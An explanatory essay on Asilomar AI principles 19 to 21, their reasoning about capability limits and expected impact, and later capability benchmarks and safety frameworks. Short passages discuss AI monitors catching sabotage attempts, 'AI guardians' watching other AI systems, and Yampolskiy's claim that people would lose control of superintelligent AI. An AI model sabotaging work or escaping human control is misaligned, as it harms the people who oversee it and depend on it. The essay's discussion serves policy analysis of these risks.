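# The Asilomar principles on AI capability and catastrophic risk, and the capability thresholds that followed

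## What did the 2017 Asilomar principles say about capability and catastrophic risk?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. FLI was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. Most of the principles cover matters such as research funding, privacy and autonomous weapons. Principles 19, 20 and 21 cover how capable AI might become and what people should do about the risk of catastrophe.

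Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on the same subject, which require stronger protections around a model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Whether the principles' reasoning holds, whether it influenced the policies, and whether the policies satisfy the principles are separate questions, but each depends on the wording of three short sentences in the principles.

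### The conference and the vote

Asilomar was the sequel to FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), Conn's account for the institute, describes a workshop for researchers with FLI grants, followed by two and a half days on economics, law, ethics and the prospect of human-level AI. One whole afternoon, titled "Science or fiction?", covered superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Attendees included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Amodei now runs Anthropic. The sponsors included Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

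Asilomar was already known in science policy for a 1975 meeting where about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, recount that the organisers recommended physical and biological containment, and that in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health wrote containment into its guidelines for funding such research. Laboratories that wanted the money therefore had a reason to comply. The 2017 AI meeting had no funding agency behind it, and Blue and Hogan object that it kept the weakness of the 1975 model, in which invited experts and firms set the terms of debate and leave the public and regulators to react.

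*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) is FLI's own account of how the principles were drafted. The organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and shortened it by looking for overlaps. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, compared the result to a meta-analysis of lists already published by Stanford University, the engineering association IEEE and the White House, as Conn reported in *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017). Before the conference, FLI surveyed the attendees and used their answers to revise the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups improved some principles, added several, and sometimes proposed competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

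The approval threshold was high, but the number of possible voters was small. Conn lists a little over 150 attendees, including those who missed the group photograph. If all of them answered the last survey, a principle needed the support of about 140 people. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which does not fit Conn's list.

A blogger who attended described the breakout discussions in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He thought most of the draft principles were "generic platitudes" and found it very funny to watch eminent people argue over them. His own table, chaired by a Harvard philosopher, reached answers that seemed obvious in hindsight. Friends told him that people elsewhere had rolled their eyes or become deeply invested, and that participants at some tables had nearly come to blows. His account is comic and partly second-hand,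 but it fits what FLI reported about rival versions.

Requiring 90% agreement favours wording that people can accept for different reasons, and the interviews FLI published afterwards show this happening. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19 but complained that it seemed to imply an imminent danger he did not believe in. Guruduth Banavar of IBM agreed with it because he wanted no artificial limits on how advanced AI could become. The vote is therefore good evidence that the participants accepted the wording, but much weaker evidence of how worried they were.

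Separately from the vote, FLI put the list online as an open letter that anyone could sign. The Cambridge research centre CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January, and the technology site Gizmodo soon afterwards reported nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. The counter on Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has since reached 5,720, although an older tally of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others still appears further down the page. California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that recites the list, gives 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, which adds up to the larger figure. By that count, fewer than a third of the signatories work in AI or robotics research.

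### What principles 19, 20 and 21 ask

The list has three parts: "Research Issues" (principles 1 to 5), "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) and "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23). The last part begins with the three principles on capability and risk, followed by one on AI systems that improve or copy themselves and one on superintelligence for the common good.

Under Principle 19, Capability Caution, we should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. A research director would go against this principle by declaring that no machine will ever do original science and planning accordingly. She could still think such a machine unlikely, as long as she kept the question open. The principle contains no forecast of whether or when AI will match human beings.

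Readers soon gave principle 19 a stronger meaning. Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017) explained it as the view that, until there is concrete evidence, it is safer to assume that AI has no upper limits. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted the list to require more transparency, wrote in passing in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that principles 19 and 20 describe AI's "unlimited potential". But assuming that AI has no upper limits is itself a strong assumption about those limits, so it conflicts with a literal reading of principle 19. Conn may have meant only a working assumption for planners. That can be a sensible policy, but it needs an argument that is not in the principle.

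The wording is vague. "We" could mean the signatories, the research field or everyone. The principle does not define a "strong" assumption or specify which capabilities matter, though a limit on skill at chess would have very different consequences from a limit on skill at designing pathogens. The opening clause also makes the advice depend on the lack of expert consensus. If experts came to agree on a ceiling, the stated reason for caution would no longer apply, even if they were wrong, and no one is responsible for declaring that they have agreed.

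Principle 20, "Importance", states that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017) compares this change to fire, agriculture and the industrial revolution. The change may be good or bad, so the principle covers preparation for great benefits as well as for harm. It goes beyond principle 19 in calling for spending, but does not specify how much or by whom. It also does not define when AI counts as "advanced". Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who signed the list, told FLI that she expected profound change before AI reached that point, so on her view anyone who waits for "advanced" AI before planning will start late.

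Principle 21, titled "Risks", states that the risks AI systems pose, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". It uses "must" instead of "should". Mitigation means making a harm less likely or less severe, so the principle requires action as well as planning.

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's prospects; Blue and Hogan speak of threats to humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive and could recover. The principle joins the two kinds of risk with an "or" and defines neither. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers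 of highly capable AI, complained to Conn in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017) that the principle mentions existential risk without explaining what it means.

The principles also do not define "expected impact". The term usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected impact of 100 deaths. Lin doubted that the drafters had settled on this meaning, and asked whether "commensurate" referred to the probability, the damage or the product of the two. The answer makes a large difference for enormous but very improbable harms.

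Principle 21 covers the risks of AI systems in general, not only long-term ones, and the word "especially" only sets a priority among them. Most of the people Conn interviewed took it to be about long-term risk, as its heading, "Longer-term Issues", suggests. Weld read it more broadly. He pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in forty-five minutes, and observed that the system was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had hurt nobody. He thought the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning what it has the power to do and what constrains it. Someone who agrees with him can fully endorse principle 21 and still doubt that capability is the right thing to monitor.

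### How far the principles are from rules

AI companies later published *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for finding and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk, such as blocking dangerous requests, monitoring what a model does, or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft.

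A capability threshold differs from a *risk threshold*, which limits the probability and severity of harm. Whether a model can guide a beginner through making a toxin is a question of capability. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what it refuses to do and how hard the ingredients are to buy, so two companies with equally capable models could impose very different risks on the public. Principle 21 is about risk, so a policy that measures capability must also relate it to risk to do what the principle asks.

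A fixed test makes it easier to compare documents this different. The test used here was devised for this reference and comes from none of the sources. An *operational rule* specifies who must act, on what observation, what they must do, by when, and who checks. An invented example would be: "If a developer's tests show that a model can guide a beginner through the making of a listed toxin, the developer must block such requests before release, and an outside auditor must confirm the block." Two people could disagree about whether this rule is too weak or too strict and still agree on whether a company had followed it.

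None of the three principles has any of the five parts. The closest any comes to naming an actor is the "we" of principle 19. Principles 20 and 21 call for managing AI and mitigating risks without naming anyone to do it. No observation triggers a duty. Principle 19 mentions the lack of consensus, but that was true of the whole field in 2017 and doesn't identify a particular event or system. "Planning" and "mitigation" are kinds of activity rather than specific acts, and either could mean a one-page memorandum or a billion-dollar research programme. The principles set no deadline and name no one to check compliance. If a company claimed to follow all three, an outsider would have no way to show that it was wrong.

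Other principles on the list are more specific, so this vagueness was avoidable. Principle 5, on racing, applies to teams that develop AI systems. Principle 8 requires autonomous systems involved in judicial decisions to provide a satisfactory explanation that a "competent human authority" can audit. It specifies when it applies, what is required and who can check, and omits only who is responsible and the deadline. However, courts already existed in 2017, whereas no institution was responsible for auditing the most capable AI systems for catastrophic risk.

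Soares offered Conn a replacement for principle 21 that he thought was stronger. His version is about machines that learn and plan across many real-world domains at least as well as people do. In it, he says that mishandling this technology would create enormous risks of accident worldwide, and he calls for trusting relations among researchers so that nobody feels pressure to cut corners. This version is more specific about the danger, but it would still fail most of the test. Its description of the machines could become a trigger if someone devised a way to measure whether a machine fits it.

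A statement of principle need not contain any of the test's five parts, so falling far short of the test is not a failure. The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped to provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Gizmodo noted that the list made no provision for enforcement or updating and that developers could ignore it without consequence. Lin replied that norms can work without penalties. The United States had not signed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, he said, but abided by it because breaking so strong a norm would be politically damaging. The comparison makes principles 20 and 21 look stronger than they are, though, because "commensurate" care is harder to recognise than a landmine. Lin also told Conn that norms and principles were much better than nothing, but would give people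 "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the local organisers, told Gizmodo that how seriously people take AI's opportunities and risks "has to scale with how capable it is". He thought clear assessments and forecasts would be a good place to start. He came closest at the time to identifying what was missing, because a rule could depend on an assessment of what a given system can do.

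## Why avoid assuming upper limits on AI capability?

The people who signed principle 19 gave different reasons for agreeing with it, which lead to different plans. Some wanted researchers to keep an open mind about how capable AI could become. Others wanted researchers to prepare for the most capable AI they could imagine, and one worried that low expectations would hold the technology back.

### Three readings of principle 19

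Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, stayed closest to the principle's text. He told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that it seemed incorrect to assume either that AI will reach superhuman ability or that it has some limit short of that. He pointed out that AI had gone through exciting periods before and that the progress had not always continued. On this reading, people should suspend judgement about how far AI will advance, which leaves open what they should do or pay for.

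Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that designers in cryptography assume the worst case by default, and that AI safety researchers should likewise assume that AI "will become maximally capable and prepare accordingly". Conn similarly comments that it is safer to assume no upper limits. A planner can follow this advice while thinking that such AI is unlikely. Stefano Ermon of Stanford University told Conn that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined the present, so the future is very hard to predict, and that when prediction is that hard it is better to play it safe. That conclusion needs more support than he gave it, because someone who cannot predict the future may not know which course is safe.

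In *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (Conn, 2017), Guruduth Banavar of IBM defined intelligence as the ability to process information from all possible sources and use it to predict and adapt, and he thought machines might well be able to do that. He focused on benefits, which he expected to come from people and AI working together on health, education and the environment, and he considered autonomous AI "too far out". When he said that he wanted no artificial limits on how advanced AI could be, he may have meant only that researchers should not think too small, which is close to Selman's view. He may also have meant that nobody should restrict AI. Principle 19 doesn't support that, because it is about assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and people may restrict AI because they expect it to become very capable.

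The difference affects practical decisions. Suppose a company is about to train a much larger model, and its safety staff propose waiting until the company can protect the model from theft. A manager who suspends judgement will not dismiss the chance that the model will be dangerous, but she still has to decide whether that chance justifies the delay. A manager who plans for the worst case has a strong reason to wait, while one who thinks the principle forbids limits on progress has a reason to go ahead.

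### The safety argument

Worst-case planning is the most demanding of these readings and the only one with a developed argument. The argument is that experts disagree about how capable AI can become, and that underestimating it would be worse than overestimating it, so people should prepare for highly capable AI.

The fullest defence of the second premise is *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness* (2017), a blog post by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg advises designing for the most awkward possibility. A cryptographer should assume that her adversary is smarter than she is and has more computing power, and someone testing a new explosive should stand as far away as possible. In most engineering projects the awkward possibility is that the project fails, so people come to see low expectations as cautious.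 With AI, Sandberg argues, the most awkward outcome for society is that it succeeds radically and soon. His examples fall well short of extinction: autonomous hedge funds that outwit human traders, automated engineering available to anybody, and large-scale identity theft.

Sandberg describes this as reasoning from potential loss rather than from probability, but his argument still depends partly on probability. He says that some risks are unlikely enough for rational people to ignore, but that they need good reasons to believe a risk is that unlikely, and uncertainty alone is not one. This qualification makes the argument stronger, because disagreement among experts does not show that highly capable AI is probable and would not by itself justify preparing for it. But the disagreement does mean that a planner who cannot tell which experts are right cannot put the probability near zero just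 because some of them say it will never happen.

The argument also assumes that companies need time to build adequate safeguards. If a company could build them in a week once a dangerous model existed, it would do better to wait and see. Sandberg accepts that more information is sometimes worth having, but notes that it can cost too much and that some relevant facts may be impossible to know in advance. Where people cannot yet justify acting against a possible harm, he thinks they should at least monitor developments.

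Sandberg adds that nobody should assume a very high limit either, a point most of the signatories passed over. Perhaps problem-solving systems cannot keep more than seven things in working memory at once, or manipulating people is simply too hard. He concludes that people should not count on very capable AI to solve the problems that very capable AI creates, for example by having one smart system watch over another, though he does not think the possibility of such limits gives anyone grounds to relax.

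Dan Weld, who had accepted principle 19 with misgivings, was more hopeful about such arrangements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he suggested that AI systems with superhuman skill in one narrow field could be a significant counterbalance to any more general AI, and cited Oren Etzioni's proposal for "AI guardians" that monitor other AI systems. Sandberg would advise planning on the assumption that the guardians will work poorly.

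Planners can leave a margin for error by assuming that AI will be very capable of causing harm but mediocre at helping. The two assumptions would be inconsistent as beliefs, but using them this way is ordinary engineering. A bridge designer assumes heavy traffic and weak steel without believing that both are likely. The margin can shrink as evidence comes in. If tests show that a monitoring system catches nine out of ten attempts at sabotage, planners can rely on roughly that rate, provided that the tests resemble the conditions in which they will use the system.

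### What preparation costs

The argument for preparing holds only when the probability of highly capable AI is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the damage that preparing prevents. Suppose such AI would do $100 billion of damage to an unprepared world, and preparing costs $1 billion and prevents all the damage. If *p* is the probability that AI becomes this capable, a world that does not prepare has an expected loss of $100 billion × *p*, while a world that prepares pays $1 billion whatever happens. Preparing is the better choice when *p* is above 1%. If preparing costs $10 billion, *p* has to be above 10%.

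Yampolskiy claimed that if people prepare for maximally capable AI and turn out to be wrong, they "will still be in great shape". Someone who puts the probability of such AI at 5% expects the preparation to be unnecessary in nineteen cases out of twenty. If preparing means giving up 1% of what the disaster would destroy, that hardly matters, and he is right. If it means giving up 10%, the world gives up more than the 5% it would expect to lose without preparing, and it would do better not to prepare.

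The comparison with cryptography understates the burden of assuming the worst about AI. A longer encryption key takes a little more computing time, but assuming the worst about AI might mean holding back a useful medical system for years while patients who need it go without. Cryptographers also limit the worst case they consider. Most everyday encryption is secure only against an adversary who cannot perform an astronomically large number of calculations. Cryptographers accept this limit openly because a system without it would be too cumbersome for most purposes.

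The assumption that preparation prevents all the damage is also optimistic. If it prevents only half, the break-even probabilities double, to 2% and 20%. And if AI becomes so capable that no safeguard works, preparation prevents nothing, so by this arithmetic no probability could justify paying for it. Yampolskiy came close to believing this. In the same interview with Conn, he said that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems, and that part of his work was to find out whether the control problem can be solved. He hoped to gain time to look for a solution, which would still have some value. But "maximally capable" is an awkward assumption for choosing safeguards, because the AI worth preparing for is capable enough to do great damage but not so capable that preparation is useless.

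Commenting on the Importance principle, Yampolskiy also said that it is impossible to over-prepare for human-level AI. In the example, however, anyone who spends more than 100 has over-prepared, even if the AI is certain to arrive. He could answer that human extinction is a far greater loss than any figure in the example. But then almost any expense would be worthwhile at almost any probability, which raises a separate problem about tiny probabilities of enormous harms.

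Weld's objection can go into the same calculation. He feared that talk of superhuman AI would distract people from bigger, nearer and more certain problems, such as job losses and the need for guaranteed healthcare, education and a basic income. The calculation should then count what the same people could otherwise have achieved, as well as the money spent. Suppose the same effort could instead prevent 5 units of harm that is certain to happen. Preparing for capable AI is then the better use of it only when 100 × *p* is greater than 5, rather than 1. The form of the argument stays the same, but the probability it needs rises from 1% to 5%. Weld himself told the Future of Life Institute that he applauded research on the problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly able as a person, but did not want it to crowd out everything else.

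Two things weaken the objection. First, much of the work serves both purposes. Weld wanted more research on systems that can explain what they have learned, and said that people would need it for medical AI long before they needed it for AGI. That research would still have some value even if highly capable AI never comes. Second, some of Weld's nearer problems also depend on capability. He worried much more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so on its own. How much the terrorist can achieve depends on what the system can do, so a planner who assumes that AI will never be much good at biology or hacking could badly underestimate the danger that worried Weld more.

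Weld also expected AI to become superhuman in one field after another long before it became superhuman in general. If he was right, "upper limits on future AI capabilities" is best read as applying to each field separately. A planner can then ask what harm would follow from misjudging AI's limits in hacking or virology, without taking a position on whether machines will ever think like people.

### How assumed limits have fared

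The fairest way to judge assumptions about limits is to look at predictions made before the results came in, and mathematics provides several. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the FrontierMath test in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its unpublished problems, which ran in three tiers from hard undergraduate work to research questions a new doctoral student might meet. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, predicted that the third tier would "resist AIs for several years", as Wolf (2025) reported.

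Epoch added a fourth tier in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that professors and postdoctoral researchers typically worked for weeks on each problem, and that Epoch had said on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score at release was about 5% according to QbitAI and 6.3% according to Wolf. The record then rose to 13% with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical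 shortcuts and that Astra's solution was close to his own.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch published a corrected edition in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. The errors mean that some of the early scores were probably too low, but they cannot explain most of the rise. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 31 needed no change. At the launch in July 2025, all the models Epoch had tried had solved three problems between them, so they had solved at most three of those 31. Astra's score of 97.6% on the corrected set means that it missed about one problem.

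Leaked answers do not seem to explain OpenAI's results either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and their solutions, including 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not seen and only 25% of the others. The samples are small and the difference may be chance, but leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. Anthropic, which did not pay for the test, got similar results. In June 2026, about nineteen months after Tao predicted that the problems would resist AI for several years, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the corrected fourth, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

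Mathematics might be a special case, since a computer can check the answers. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, instead has a model play unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal for itself. Ordinary people can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both figures come from the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the same harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

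Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that AI would keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could finish. But Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The people were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for their skill at puzzles, so this does not show that Astra beats good players.

Astra achieved that efficiency, and a score of 99.9%, on a different harness, with features that OpenAI designed to let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long records. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher number,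 but ARC Prize ran the later comparison on Astra and also found a large gap. Part of the apparent limit on the models came from the test conditions, which is a good reason to be slow to infer a ceiling from a low score.

These cases are a biased sample. People who design tests choose problems that current models fail, so scores can do little but rise, and companies work hard to raise them. People are also more likely to retell a prediction of a limit that failed than one that held. Sandberg wrote in 2017 that wild dreams about AI had rarely come true, and the optimists' failed predictions belong in the record as much as the sceptics'. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that well-informed people named particular tasks they expected to hold AI back for years, and were wrong by a wide margin. That is a strong reason not to plan around such a limit, but it is little evidence about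 whether a higher one exists.

### Whether there is still no consensus

AI models still have some limits. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems of the kind associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. Astra solved two. That score is low, but nobody else had solved the other 66 either. An early version of Astra had already produced new results on ten well-known open questions in August. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said at the time that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each one. Models might solve more of these problems with a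 larger budget, but no one can yet tell how many.

Experts disagree about how capable AI is and how capable it will become. In 2017, some expected human-level or even superhuman AI within a couple of decades, while others thought nobody would ever build it. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on about this time as the moment AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called Astra a major step but declined to call it AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The mathematician Daniel Litt has argued that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", strong in some areas and weak in others, for a long time. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which lists his interview, gives a small example of the same pattern in Astra, which leads other models in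 mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

Live Science also asked leading mathematicians how close AI was to replacing them. Some doubted its ability to solve problems in the short term, though most found the speed of progress frightening. Tao now expects that within a few years AI will be able to work through thousands of conjectures.

There is still no consensus about how capable AI can become. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that AI can do research-level mathematics, and the argument has moved to open-ended work, where nobody has set the problem in advance and no program can check the answer.

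The poor record of forecasts like those about FrontierMath is a better reason for caution than the lack of consensus that principle 19 cites, because it would still apply if experts agreed. This caution doesn't rule out describing the limits of current models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated in a newsletter that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach "for today's models". Later models went well past 70%, but this didn't contradict the estimate, which covered only the models available at the time.

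## What does planning "commensurate with expected impact" require?

Principles 20 (Importance) and 21 (Risks) both use the word "commensurate", meaning in proportion. Under the Importance principle, planning should be in proportion to the "profound change" advanced AI could bring, but the principle doesn't include how probable that change is. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who discussed it with Conn, thought the same principle would apply to any society-changing technology. He said it would have been true of the steam engine, and arguably of social media and the internet, which people had failed to plan for well. The Risks principle gives a more definite measure, since effort should be in proportion to each risk's expected impact, which a planner can calculate if she has the right numbers.

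### Probability times severity

For a single possible harm, the formula is:

expected impact = probability × severity

If a risk has several possible outcomes, the planner multiplies each outcome's probability by its impact and adds the results. A chemical store might have a 1% chance each year of a fire that kills 10 people and a 0.1% chance of an explosion that kills 500. The fire contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the explosion contributes 0.5, so most of the expected impact comes from the less likely event.

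Yampolskiy relied on this arithmetic when he told Conn that even a small probability of an existential risk matters a great deal when multiplied by everyone it would affect. Selman agreed that a small chance of a very high consequence deserves serious attention, at least from some AI scientists, and was "quite certain" that the chance was not zero. But a planner needs a more specific estimate to calculate the expected impact, because a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-100-million chance means 80.

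Patrick Lin used the smaller of these probabilities, 0.000001%, in his objection to principle 21. He imagined a catastrophe, perhaps from AI or an asteroid, that would affect everyone in the world, and said that numbers this large would "break the formula every time". To see the problem, compare two risks over the coming year. One is a 0.000001% chance of human extinction, which would kill 8 billion people. The other is a 10% chance of an industrial accident that would kill 1,000. A planner would divide her effort very differently under each of the three meanings of "commensurate" that Lin distinguished:

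| Effort in proportion to | Extinction | Accident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.000001% | 10% | The accident gets 10 million times as much effort |
| Level of damage | 8 billion deaths | 1,000 deaths | Extinction gets 8 million times as much effort |
| Expected deaths | 80 | 100 | The accident gets 1.25 times as much effort |

The expected deaths are nearly equal, yet few people would plan for the two risks alike. Some would put almost all their effort into preparing for the accident because, at 10% a year, it will probably happen within a decade, while the extinction risk is so small that it would take about 100 million years to become likely. Others would give extinction priority because nobody would be left to recover from it. The figure of 8 billion counts only people alive now. If the planner adds 100 billion people who would otherwise be born later, the expected loss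 from extinction rises from 80 lives to 1,080, more than ten times that of the accident. Principle 21 mentions existential risk but does not specify whether to count future people.

The result is also very sensitive to the probability of extinction, which nobody knows. Raising it from one in 100 million to one in 10 million raises the expected deaths from 80 to 800, and no one can tell those two chances apart. A planner who follows the formula strictly would move most of her budget from preventing the accident to preventing extinction because of a guess. Lin's objection is therefore strongest against using the formula to divide a budget between a well-understood risk and a very speculative one. It doesn't show that the risk from AI is as small as the one he imagined.

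### How improbable a risk must be before people can ignore it

One way to avoid Lin's problem is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment does this. The assessment leaves out emerging risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years, as well as those more than two years away. Lin's extinction risk is a thousand times less likely than the probability cut-off. But the cut-off ignores severity, so it excludes a local disaster and human extinction at the same probability. It also relies on officials' estimates for the kinds of risk they find hardest to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that some forecasts put severe AI risks well above the cut-off.

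The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present harms. Price thought the editors would need to be extremely confident to dismiss a risk of that size, and that they lacked the expertise to justify that confidence.

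His rule puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk. Price takes a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both cases, how much evidence people need before they act depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

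Price uses commercial aviation to estimate a rough limit. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year give roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he calls a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk for AI that could threaten the human species. Lin's risk of one in 100 million is below that figure, so a planner might be able to ignore it even under this low limit, though the acceptable risk could be lower still. A planner would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each AI model, each year or the whole history of the technology. If companies released 100 models a year, each with a one-in-10-million chance of causing extinction, the yearly risk would be about one in 100,000.

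If the threshold for taking a risk seriously keeps falling as the potential harm grows, every story about the end of the world could meet it. Price's safeguard is to listen to experts, as far as one can tell who they are, and he notes that many leading scientists are worried about AI. This makes his rule a good guide to which risks deserve investigation, but a much weaker guide to how much to spend on them, because that still depends on how probable they are.

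Price's main historical example shows how unreliable a stated probability can be. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's management was aiming for a catastrophic failure risk of one in 100,000 launches. NASA engineers put the risk at about one in 100, which implied a thousand times as many expected deaths per launch as the target. NASA had already built and flown the shuttle, whereas nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

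### Putting effort where it does most good

Soares objected to principle 21 for a different reason. He told Conn that even if everyone knew the expected impact of each risk, attention should be proportional to how useful it would be. A large risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less attention than a smaller one that people can reduce.

In the example, suppose that $1 million could either halve the accident risk or cut the extinction risk by a thousandth. Halving a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths prevents 50 expected deaths, while cutting an expected 80 deaths by a thousandth prevents 0.08. Spending the money on the accident risk therefore prevents 625 times as many expected deaths, even though the two risks have nearly the same expected impact.

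Even so, the accident shouldn't necessarily receive all the money. If each further million halves the remaining accident risk, the second million prevents 25 expected deaths, the tenth about 0.1 and the eleventh about 0.05. By then the money is better spent on the extinction risk. Economists call this comparing marginal benefits, the good that the next unit of spending would do. A planner might therefore be right to spend little on a large risk today and much more later, once researchers have found a way to reduce it. She may need to fund some research first, because often the only way to find out whether a risk can be reduced is to try.

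Soares's rule suits a government or charity deciding which problems to work on, but it needs an addition for a company that is creating the risk. If an AI developer cannot find a safeguard that works, following the rule alone would mean spending its safety budget on something else and releasing the model anyway. But the developer could also reduce the risk by holding the model back. Soares said the principle was missing a separate claim, that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risks whenever possible. He added that many ways of designing AI with superhuman abilities across many fields, including the default ones, would carry such risks.

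His proposed replacement for principle 21 calls for "extraordinary care" and drops both "commensurate" and "expected impact". This avoids Lin's arithmetic, but only by assuming that the danger is large. Someone who doubts that assumption could accept principle 21 and argue that the expected impact is small, but would have no reason to accept the call for extraordinary care.

Dan Weld endorsed principle 21, but one of his worries was that it seemed to assume a significant probability that AI poses an existential risk. Planning in proportion to expected impact doesn't depend on that assumption, because a small expected impact calls for only a small effort.

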